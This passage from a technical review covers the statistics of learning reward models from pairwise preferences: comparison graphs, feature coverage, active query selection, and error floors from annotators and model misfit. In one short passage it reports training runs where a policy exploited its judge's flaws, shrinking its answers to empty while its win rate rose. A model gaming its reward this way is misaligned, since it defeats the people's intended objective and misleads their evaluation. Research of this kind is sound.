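The ranges are wide because the upper bound assumes that every pattern of error is as weakly constrained as the least constrained one. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) criticises bounds based on $\lambda_2$ for missing the correct rates and recommends using resistance instead. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) prove upper and lower bounds in terms of resistance that nearly match when each link has many comparisons. These bounds put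 the path at the $d^3/n$ end of the range. For nearly equal items, the resistance formula gives about $0.67d^3/n$ for the path and $0.25d^3/n$ for a large barbell.

A barbell is easy to create by accident, for example when two teams each compare their own items and only one pair links the two sets. With two groups of 50 items and 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over the links, the connecting link gets only about 41. The estimated gap between typical items in different groups then has a variance of 0.11. Moving 1% of the comparisons (1,000) to the connecting link reduces this to 0.012.

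A good graph doesn't need to include every pair. For 1,000 items, comparing each pair once would take 499,500 queries. An expander is a graph in which each item has only a few opponents but no large group of items is poorly connected to the rest. Shah and colleagues show that it also achieves an error of order $d^2/n$, and they recommend it over the complete graph for small datasets. Choosing opponents at random usually produces an expander, and with ten opponents per item it includes only 5,000 pairs.

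Shah and colleagues also tested graph shapes on Mechanical Turk, with separate tasks about the sizes of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. For each task they recruited 140 workers and randomly assigned them to one of five graphs: complete, expander, two-dimensional grid, barbell or path. They then repeatedly drew five workers and estimated the true values from those workers' answers. The complete graph did best and the path worst, as the theory predicts. This is useful evidence because real workers may not choose as the model assumes. They caution that such departures could change the ranking of graphs in other tasks.

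### When the rewards are far apart

The results so far favour the complete graph, but lopsided comparisons can cancel its advantage. Suppose the 11 items are equally spaced, the chain runs in order from worst to best, and the star has the middle item at its centre. The table gives the variance of the estimated gap between the worst and best items, again with 1,000 comparisons.

| Reward gap between neighbours | Chain in order | All 55 pairs | Star |
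|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 440 |

At a spacing of 1, the chain and the complete graph are equally precise. The complete graph has many more routes, but it spends most of its comparisons on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. At a spacing of 2, the chain is about three times better. The star is worst for widely spaced items because it compares both extremes with something five places away. (At a spacing of 2, its estimate would usually be infinite, since 100 comparisons at a gap of 10 almost never contain an upset.)

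The worst-case bounds of Shah and colleagues include this trade-off only in a constant that depends on the largest allowed reward. A star design is risky when the central item is a weak baseline, and a chain works well only if the researcher already knows the approximate order. Random pairs are a reasonable compromise when the rewards differ by only a few units.

### From links to features

In language-model data, where most pairs are isolated, shared features such as length or accuracy take the place of links. The Laplacian then becomes the matrix

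$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})^{\top},$$

where $\phi_{i,1}$ and $\phi_{i,2}$ are the feature lists of the two answers in pair $i$. This is the covariance of the feature differences, if the differences average zero. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out that it reduces to the Laplacian when every item has a feature of its own.

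For a new pair whose features differ by $x$, the variance of the estimated gap is about

$$\frac{4}{n}\,x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$$

if most choices in the dataset are close to even. The variance is small if the dataset contains many pairs that differ in the same way as the new one.

Suppose that the two answers in every pair differ by one unit in length and one unit in accuracy, and that the longer answer is also the more accurate in 99% of pairs. With 10,000 comparisons, the estimated reward gap between a long, accurate answer and a short, inaccurate one has a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard deviation is 0.2 for the gap between a long, inaccurate answer and a short, accurate one, because only 100 of the comparisons are between answers of that kind. If the longer answer were more accurate in every pair, no number of comparisons could separate the effect of length from that of accuracy,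 and the reward model might give higher rewards to longer answers when annotators had actually preferred accurate ones.

Adding pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate fixes this, but adding prompts or annotators does not if the new pairs differ in the same way as the old ones.

Counting pairs can also overstate the amount of evidence. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, asked annotators to rank several answers at once, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these are not independent judgements. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the split pairs still leads to the true reward, although fitting whole rankings gives a lower variance in large samples. In their simulations, the difference was larger for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four.

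### A good fit and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues also analyse how poor coverage affects a policy. For a reward model with $k$ weights, they first bound the typical error on the pairs in the dataset. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, its root mean square is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed rewards. This is the familiar $1/n$ rate for squared error, and it holds even if some directions have no coverage at all, because errors in those directions don't affect the pairs in the dataset.

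A policy, however, may choose behaviour that no such pair resembles. The following example from their paper has four possible actions with two relevant features:

| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second, so D is the best action. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between A and B, and one is between B and C. As $n$ grows, the comparisons of A and B determine the second weight more precisely, but the first weight still depends on a single answer. The annotator has a 27% chance of preferring B to C. When that happens, the fitted first weight is positive, and the policy picks A or B, which gives at least 1 less reward than D.

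The average loss therefore stays at or above 0.1 however large $n$ is. But the average error on the dataset shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, because the misjudged pair makes up a smaller share of the data. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. A researcher who tested the reward model only on held-out comparisons from the same source would see it improve while the policy stayed as unreliable as before.

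The example is extreme because the number of comparisons between B and C never grows. If even 1% of the comparisons were between B and C, the problem would disappear in a large enough dataset. But training a real policy can make poor coverage worse, because it favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, and the predictions are most likely to be far too high where the data are least informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that the reward is "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

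One remedy is pessimism. The method of Zhu and colleagues considers all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the answers, and chooses the policy whose reward is best under the least favourable of them. In the example it picks D. The advantage of D over C depends only on the second weight, which the data determine well, while the case for A or B rests on one answer. The loss of this method is at most of the same order as the error on the dataset, multiplied by

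$$\sqrt{(\phi^{*}-v)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi^{*}-v)}.$$

Here $\phi^{*}$ is the average feature list of the best policy's behaviour, and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common feature list in the data. The factor is small if the comparisons cover the difference between $\phi^{*}$ and $v$. In the example of length and accuracy, the factor is about 1 if the best behaviour is longer and more accurate than the reference, and 10 if it is shorter and more accurate.

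This method is hard to apply exactly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near behaviour that the data cover. Their guarantee assumes fixed features. For rewards that depend nonlinearly on the weights, their error bound contains a term that does not shrink with more data, and they leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

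### Which comparisons are enough?

Good coverage of the best policy's behaviour is enough for one task, but a researcher may want to reuse the reward with a different robot or in a changed environment. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) therefore ask which queries identify a reward that is accurate everywhere. They call a reward compatible if it reproduces the annotator's choice probabilities for every pair of behaviours, and they call a set of queries sufficient if it rules out all incompatible rewards.

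They consider control tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, where each combination of state and action has its own reward at each step. How many queries are necessary depends on the kind of answer:

- If the annotator never errs, a set fixed in advance may need all $HSA(SA-1)/2$ pairs. With five states, five actions and five steps, that is 1,500 queries.
- If each query revealed the exact choice probability, $H(SA-1)$ queries would be enough, or 120 in the same example.

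Error-free answers require so many pairs because they reveal only the order. If two items are neighbours in the true order, both beat the same items and lose to the same items, so only a direct comparison can show which is better. Drago and colleagues prove that omitting one necessary query can cause an error as large as the whole reward range in the worst case. An exact probability reveals the size of a gap, so the compared pairs only need to link all the items at each step into one connected graph.

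Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator's choice between two items is random, so the researcher has to repeat each query to estimate the probability $p$ that one item is preferred. Drago and colleagues judge a set of queries by its most lopsided pair, the one with the lowest $p(1-p)$, and conclude that the best set compares each item with the next one in order of reward. In their simulations with rewards between 0 and 5, this lowest value averaged about 0.16 with 9 items per step and 0.24 with 49, close to the maximum of 0.25. It rises because more items in the same range leave smaller reward gaps between neighbours, which brings $p$ closer to 1/2.

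But this chain is best only among sets with the fewest links that can identify the reward, and a larger set can estimate it more precisely. For $d$ items at one step, their guarantee corresponds to a total squared error of order $d^4/n$, the upper end of the range that Shah and colleagues give for a path. With 25 nearly equal items, spreading the same number of comparisons over all 300 pairs would cut the total variance to about a ninth of the chain's.

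## Does choosing the queries actively reduce the variance?

Active query selection can considerably reduce the variance of a reward estimate by using fewer queries on pairs whose answers would add little information. It can't make the variance fall faster than 1/n, because each preference provides only a limited amount of Fisher information. The reduction depends on the selection rule and the available pairs, and some rules do worse than picking pairs at random.

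Most rules work in a loop. The system fits a reward model to the answers so far, gives every candidate pair a score, asks annotators about the highest-scoring pairs, and fits the model again. The rules differ in how they calculate the score.

### Disagreement and coin flips

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by ensemble disagreement. If model $k$ out of $m$ in the ensemble predicts that A beats B with probability $p_k$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the pair's score is the variance

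$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

Training several large models takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gets a similar measure from a single model. The method uses the curvature of the loss to work out how far the weights in the last layer (about 512 in the paper's language-model setup) could move while still fitting the answers well. This range determines how uncertain each predicted win probability is.

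Another rule, information gain, measures how much an answer should narrow down the set of plausible reward functions. It uses entropy, $H(p)$, which is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}H(p_k)$$

Here $H(\bar p)$ is the total uncertainty about the annotator's answer. The average of the $H(p_k)$ is the part that would remain even if we knew which model was right, because annotators' choices are partly random. Only the difference between the two is uncertainty about the reward, which the answer can reduce.

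The table shows three pairs, each judged by two reward models.

| Pair | Predicted gaps | Predicted chance that A wins | Total uncertainty | Coin-flip part | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed tie | 0 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disputed | 2.2 and −2.2 | 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Agreed winner | 6 and 10 | 99.75% and 99.995% | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The average prediction is 50% for both the agreed tie and the disputed pair, so a rule based only on this average could not distinguish them. But of the two, only the disputed pair would give evidence for one model over the other, and that evidence would be strong. For the agreed winner, the models' reward gaps differ by 4, but both models predict practically the same answer, so asking wouldn't settle the disagreement.

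Closely matched pairs are therefore the most informative only when the size of the gap is still uncertain. If every plausible reward function already puts the gap near zero, there is little left to measure. When the models disagree only slightly, the information gain is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,v,$$

where $v$ is the current variance of the estimated gap. (This version uses natural logarithms instead of bits.) A useful query needs both an uncertain gap and an answer that responds to it.

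*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to construct a query from scratch. It represents items and a person's taste as points in a space, and assumes that the person usually prefers the item nearer to their taste. The method centres the pair on the current best estimate of that taste, which makes both answers equally likely overall. It then separates the two items along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, so that people with different tastes would give different answers. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the paper's model also assumes that people choose unreliably between very dissimilar items, so the method keeps the items a moderate distance apart.

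### A choice between two queries

Optimal design is a branch of statistics that plans experiments to make estimates as precise as possible. For a reward model with fixed features, D-optimal design chooses queries to maximise the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, $M$. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible weights. Adding a comparison between two items whose features differ by $x$ changes it to

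$$\det\bigl(M+p(1-p)\,xx^\top\bigr)=\det(M)\,\bigl(1+p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1}x\bigr).$$

Since $x^\top M^{-1}x$ is approximately $v$, the current variance of the pair's gap, the best next query has the largest $p(1-p)\,v$. The formula for information gain contains the same quantity, so the two rules rank pairs in the same order when uncertainties are small.

As an example, suppose that a reward model has one weight for length and one for accuracy. The answers so far carry Fisher information of 25 about the length weight and 4 about the accuracy weight, so the variances are 0.04 and 0.25. The current estimates are 0 for length and 2 for accuracy. The system can ask about one of two pairs:

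- In pair A, one answer is a unit longer, so the predicted chance of winning is 50%.
- In pair B, one answer is a unit more accurate, and its predicted chance of winning is 88%.

| Rule | Quantity to maximise | Pair A | Pair B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to a tie | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.105 | A |
| Ensemble disagreement | variance of $p$ | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | B, narrowly |
| Information gain | $\tfrac12 p(1-p)v$ | 0.005 | 0.013 | B |
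| D-optimal design | determinant (now 100) | 101.0 | 102.6 | B |

Pair A's answer is less predictable, but it tests the length weight, which is already known fairly precisely. Pair B gives less information per unit of gap but reduces the overall uncertainty more. B ranks only slightly above A on ensemble disagreement, because the variance of $p$ is roughly $(p(1-p))^2v$ and squaring $p(1-p)$ further lowers the score of lopsided pairs.

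In a neural network, the features change during training. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) show in *PILAF* that the information in a preference has the same form in this case, but with the feature difference replaced by the difference between the two rewards' gradients, which list how much each reward would change if each weight changed slightly. They conclude that the best pairs have similar rewards but very different gradients.

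### What theory promises

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) applies D-optimal design to both scores and rankings. In each query, an annotator sees a question with $K$ answers and either scores all of them or ranks them. With two answers, a query yields either two scores or one preference. Before any feedback is collected, the paper's method, Dope, calculates what share of the queries each question should receive.

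For a reward with $d$ features, they prove that the largest squared error over all the questions is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{n}\ \text{ for scores}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{K^6d^2}{n}\ \text{ for rankings,}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The $K^6$, which is 64 for pairs, rests on an earlier inequality that may be loose in $K$, so it isn't evidence that scores are better. Both bounds have the usual 1/n rate.

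Mukherjee and colleagues also give an example in which uniform random selection is much worse. Only one of the $L$ questions provides information about a certain feature. With 400 questions and 1,000 queries, random selection picks that question two or three times, while the optimal design picks it about 500 times. The bound for random selection in this example is of order $dL/n$, so it grows with the number of uninformative questions.

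In experiments, Dope needed fewer queries than random selection and three other methods. One experiment used 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with two answers each. After 300 queries, Dope put as many pairs in the right order as the best alternatives did after 1,000. A simulated annotator supplied the preferences, using the same choice model as the estimator and only 36 features, so the savings may be smaller with real annotators and large networks.

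Dope chooses queries using only their features, not the predicted probabilities. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design, but saw no benefit from it for pairs. In this setting, most of the saving seems to come from covering the features well, which doesn't require any answers. Their analysis of rankings assumes that no reward gap exceeds 2. Within that range, $p(1-p)$ varies only between 0.105 and 0.25, so predicting it wouldn't help much.

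Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that an adaptive rule can do better when the goal is only to learn which answer in each pair is better. Their rule calculates a confidence interval for each gap and picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{half-width of the interval}-|\text{estimated gap}|.$$

In the earlier example, the 95% interval for pair B runs from 1.02 to 2.98. It excludes zero, so the more accurate answer is almost certainly better. The interval for pair A runs from −0.39 to 0.39, which includes zero, so Zhao and Jun's rule picks A, whereas D-optimal design picks B. Their rule reduces mistakes about which answer is better but, by design, leaves large gaps imprecise, so it is the wrong choice for someone who needs low variance in every gap.

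They also design a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee that depends on the actual gaps in the data, not just on the worst possible case. The main term in the number of queries is

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{x}\frac{x^\top H_\lambda^{-1}x}{(x^\top\theta)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of queries that each pair receives, $H_\lambda$ is the resulting Fisher information per query, and $x^\top\theta$ is the true gap of a pair with feature difference $x$. A problem is hard if some pair has a large variance compared with its squared gap. Zhao and Jun prove that every reliable method needs a number of queries of at least order $8\kappa_B\rho^*$, where $\kappa_B$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at the largest gap, $B$. Apart from logarithmic and fixed factors, their main term is therefore within a factor of about 19 of the minimum if the largest gap is 5, and about 2,750 if it is 10.

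The guarantee requires a second round of data collection. Standard confidence intervals assume that the queries don't depend on earlier answers, so after the algorithm has chosen its queries, it collects fresh answers to all of them and fits the final model to those alone. If a researcher skips this step and applies the usual variance formula to actively chosen data, that theory no longer guarantees that the intervals are accurate.

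They analyse a case with $d$ separate pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. The simpler rule, which reduces the widest interval each time, takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ queries because it keeps refining its estimates for pairs whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule takes on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 200 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

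In tests on HH-RLHF with features from a frozen language model, averaged over 50 runs, this rule led to better predictions of held-out preferences than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while picking the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and nearly caught up. But in an experiment with simulated preferences, where the 40 hardest pairs out of 100 all differed in nearly the same direction, the near-tie rule concentrated on those pairs. It chose few pairs that differed in other directions, so many easy pairs still had wide intervals after 20,000 answers.

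PILAF, the method of Feng and colleagues, generates informative pairs instead of selecting them from a pool. They describe it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the current model is to give that answer than the starting model, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. PILAF works as follows:

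1. For half of the prompts, the current model generates both answers.
2. For the other half, one answer comes from a version that exaggerates the changes since the start of training, and the other from a version that partly reverses them. With $\beta=0.1$, the first version adds 10% to each change in the model's raw word scores and the second removes 10%.
3. An annotator compares the two answers, and the system updates the model.

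Their theory covers an idealised version of the method, which gathers the most information about the weights that most affect the policy's performance. If the model can represent the true reward, the expected loss in performance is of order $d/n$, whatever that reward is.

In the PILAF experiments, an existing reward model supplied the preferences for training Llama-3.1-8B. PILAF reached the final reward of the other methods with about 40% less training and annotation. In a second experiment, which collected new preferences at every step, its final reward was almost the same as with ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), but the model stayed closer to its starting point (15.4 against 21.5 on the usual measure). Generating the answers took about 1.5 times as much computation. The main results don't include the variation between runs, so they don't test the claim that PILAF makes training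 more stable.

### Uncertainty about the wrong gap

Some exploration methods choose answers whose reward is uncertain and might be high. This makes sense for scalar scores, because scoring an answer reduces the uncertainty about its reward. A preference only reduces the uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two answers compared, which may not be the difference we need to estimate.

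*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* gives an example with three possible answers, where the best has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. An existing method called VPO measures uncertainty relative to a baseline, which in the simplest case is the best answer. If the first comparison doesn't include that answer, the other two still look promising, because it is unknown how much lower their rewards are. The policy therefore picks those two nearly every time, and the annotator compares them only with each other. Collecting more of these comparisons provides no information about the best answer.

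With a probability of at least 16%, the policy then stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable objective for an exponentially long time, about 11,000 rounds if the largest possible reward is ten times the penalty weight. Random pairs would include the best answer two thirds of the time. The paper's method avoids this problem by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from the previous one, and by also measuring uncertainty relative to recent policies. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves a related result, that the bonuses in existing methods can fail to direct exploration towards uncertain answers.

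Reducing even the right kind of uncertainty isn't always useful, because a system can find the best option without precise rewards for all the poor ones. On a standard optimisation problem with two variables, Cercola and colleagues tested a rule that weighs the variance of the predicted preference against the predicted quality of the options. Over 38 runs, weighting the two equally took the fewest queries, and using either one alone took more.

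### When random selection did just as well

The most extensive negative result comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using DPO on preferences collected during training. The tasks were harmlessness and helpfulness, with prompts from HH-RLHF, and general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Existing reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) or models from the GPT-5 family supplied the preferences.

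At each step, the current model generated several answers per prompt. One method picked pairs of these answers at random. The other, active selection, first kept the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then picked the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Everything else was the same, including the number of labels. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and how much average accuracy changed on seven standard tests of general ability. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

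Active selection had no consistent advantage in win rate. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, though many of the differences were small. Each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection.

The table shows some of the more striking results, with standard deviations across the three seeds. Capability is the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

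| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability, random | Capability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% ± 20 | 76% ± 20 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 79% ± 32 | 97% ± 0.4 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% ± 1 | 66% ± 1 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% ± 2 | 44% ± 34 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
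| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% ± 0.1 | 49% ± 1 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, active selection seems to have made training much more stable. Oh and colleagues attribute the large spread under random selection to individual runs that collapsed. The figures in the first row are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing. In one collapse they describe with this model and judge, answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. Such a collapse happens when the policy exploits the judge's flaws, so the resulting spread does not measure estimator variance.

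Three seeds are too few to show that active selection prevents collapses. If one run in three collapses whatever the selection rule, there is about a 30% chance that none of three runs will collapse. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B apparently collapsed under active selection but not under random selection. Over all 27 combinations, the standard deviation of the capability change exceeded 10 points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. Active selection may reduce the risk of collapse, as Oh and colleagues suggest for fragile models, but it doesn't remove it.

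These results provide little evidence about the other selection rules in this section, because Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which selects pairs with the largest predicted gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answers to those pairs should carry the least information about the gap. In the earlier example, a third pair that differs by three units of accuracy would have a predicted gap of 6. The largest-gap rule would choose it over A and B, although it would raise the determinant only from 100 to 100.6, a smaller increase than either A or B would give.

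Such a rule can still help if the predictions are often wrong, because an answer that contradicts a confident prediction changes the model a lot. If the predictions are mostly right, most labels have little effect. In DPO, a correctly predicted pair with a gap of 4 pushes the model only about 1/28 as hard as a pair with no predicted gap. These small updates might explain why active selection often produced lower win rates and somewhat fewer collapses, but Oh and colleagues did not test this.

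### Why other experiments found a benefit

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma et al., 2025) compared several rules for choosing which pairs to label, under similar conditions, and found that the choice of rule matters. In each round, the language model generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and each rule chose 50 of them to be labelled by a reward model trained on human preferences.

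Their own rule resembles optimal design. It calculates the gradient difference for each pair and picks the pair that differs most from those already chosen, which corresponds to the largest $x^\top M^{-1}x$ without the factor $p(1-p)$. To keep the computation manageable, they compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also rescale the gradients to equal length, because shorter answers tend to have larger gradients and the rule would otherwise tend to select them.

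Models trained on these pairs generally received higher rewards than models trained on random pairs, across two tasks and three language models with two to seven billion parameters. Lin and colleagues also tested a rule based on the predicted reward gap, like the one Oh and colleagues used. It worked well for Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection for Llama-2-7B. They suggest that selecting pairs with large predicted gaps finds useful mistakes early in training, when the reward estimates are poor, but later finds mostly pairs the model already ranks correctly. The advantage of their own rule may be partly specific to the judge, because the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results.

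The studies also used different numbers of labels. Lin and colleagues added 50 per round, Mukherjee and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 in total, and Oh and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs in each setting. As labels accumulate, random selection eventually covers most of the relevant differences too. An active rule may still estimate the reward more precisely, but if the remaining error is small, the trained policy will hardly change.

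How much D-optimal selection improves on random selection depends on the pool. In the earlier dataset, where the shorter answer was the more accurate in only 1% of pairs, random selection left a standard deviation of 0.2 for gaps of that rare kind and 0.02 for the common kind. If the pool contained enough of the rare pairs, D-optimal selection would divide the queries equally between the two kinds. Both standard deviations would then be 0.028, which is a sevenfold reduction for the rare kind and a slight increase for the common kind. If the pool contained equal numbers of both kinds, random selection would do just as well.

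Oh and colleagues suspect that their pool was closer to this balanced case. The current model generated all the answers, so even random pairs were relevant to its behaviour. The positive results of Zhao and Jun and of Mukherjee and colleagues come from a different setting, where the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In that setting, better coverage directly makes the reward estimate more accurate. When training changes the whole language model and the judge has flaws that the model can exploit, a more precise reward estimate may not lead to a better policy.

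Whether asking fewer queries justifies the extra computing depends on who answers them. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* added nearly three minutes of computing per cycle. That is a lot to add when an AI judge labels pairs almost for free, but little when a human expert needs seven minutes to compare two long answers. A developer who pays for expert labels and has an uneven pool should first try a rule that covers the features well, and compare it with random selection over several seeds to check that it helps.

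## Which errors remain however many preferences are collected?

The variance of a reward estimate falls as $1/N$, but the error floor does not. For a single reward gap, the expected squared error after $N$ queries is roughly

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{v}{N} + \text{error floor},$$

where $v$ is the variance that one query would give, about 4 for nearly equal items and about 5 for a gap of 1.

Results can be stable even when the error has a floor. If all annotators favour long answers, every new dataset leads to the same wrong reward. But if the cause of the floor changes between datasets, for example because the researcher hires different annotators or compares different pairs, the results will differ however large each dataset is.

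### Too few annotators

Annotators may disagree about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the gaps they perceive have a variance of $t^2$ around the average for the whole population. A researcher recruits $A$ annotators at random, and each answers the same number of queries. The error is then about

$$\frac{t^2}{A} + \frac{v}{N}.$$

The table uses $t^2 = 0.25$ and $v = 5$.

| Annotators | Preferences | $t^2/A$ | $v/N$ | Total error |
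|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0275 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

Collecting ten times as many preferences from the same ten people reduces the error only from 0.050 to 0.0275, and more preferences from them cannot bring it below 0.025. Asking fifty people four queries each gives an error almost as low with a tenth of the preferences.

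The usual variance estimates, the Fisher formula and a bootstrap that resamples single queries, treat the answers as independent, so they give only $v/N$ and miss the variance between annotators. A bootstrap that resamples whole annotators, each with all their answers, includes both terms, but it requires a record of who answered what. According to *MixDPO* (2026), the HH-RLHF dataset comes from about 115 annotators and does not record which of them made each comparison. Two newer datasets drew on far more people, over 1,500 for PRISM and 3,196 for Community Alignment.

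If 115 annotators had all contributed equally, a $t^2$ of 0.25 would give a floor of 0.002, which is small compared with the average variance of 0.10 from fitting 4,096 weights to 160,000 preferences. The floor rises if a few people give most of the answers. If ten of the 115 gave 80% of them (an invented figure), the dataset would be equivalent to one from about 16 equally active annotators, and the floor would be 0.016. The formula also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. If contractors' preferences differ from users', hiring more contractors doesn't reduce the resulting error.

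Scalar scores have the same floor, because a person's tastes don't depend on the format of the question. They can also raise it when different people score the two answers, because their personal offsets no longer cancel. If five people score one answer and five others score the second, offsets with a standard deviation of 0.6 add 0.144 to the error, and more scores from the same ten people won't reduce that amount.

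### Choices that do not fit the model

When no single set of rewards can explain the choice probabilities for all pairs, maximum likelihood still converges, and Pukdee and colleagues prove what it converges to. The fitted rewards are those whose predicted probabilities are closest to the actual ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probabilities are equal.)

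The condition for the best fit shows why the weighting matters. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between items $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the true chance that annotators prefer $i$, then every item $i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)=\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The model must predict the right total number of wins for each item, but it can get the individual pairs wrong.

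Xing gives an example in which this reverses a ranking. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators have limited attention, so they easily notice C's flaws when they compare it with B but often miss A's advantages. The table shows one version of the example, in which all three pairs are compared equally often.

| Pair | Actual choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
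| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the fit ranks B above A. B wins 64% of its comparisons because it beats C so often, while A wins only 60%. If annotators compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fit would rank A first. Two researchers with unlimited data from the same annotators could therefore rank A and B in opposite orders because they chose different pairs. The ranking can also change within one project when a changing policy supplies the pairs, because the best fit changes with the policy.

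Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence in a simulation with 16 items. They generated one set of choices from the Bradley-Terry model and another that deviated from it but had the same best-fitting rewards, and trained a small neural network on each. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The estimated rewards moved closer to the best-fitting ones in both cases, but even the best-fitting rewards can't reproduce the choices in the second set.

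Some of the remaining error must come from the training of the network as well as from the choice model. At the $1/n$ rate, 1,024 times as many comparisons should reduce the typical error in the rewards 32-fold. The error fell only about 2.5-fold, even when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model.

Real votes deviate from the Bradley-Terry model too, though perhaps not by much. Under the model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the example above they add up to 2.4, while the actual value is 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 language models. Mismatches that no set of rewards can reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Chance alone would produce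 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more in fewer than one dataset in a hundred.

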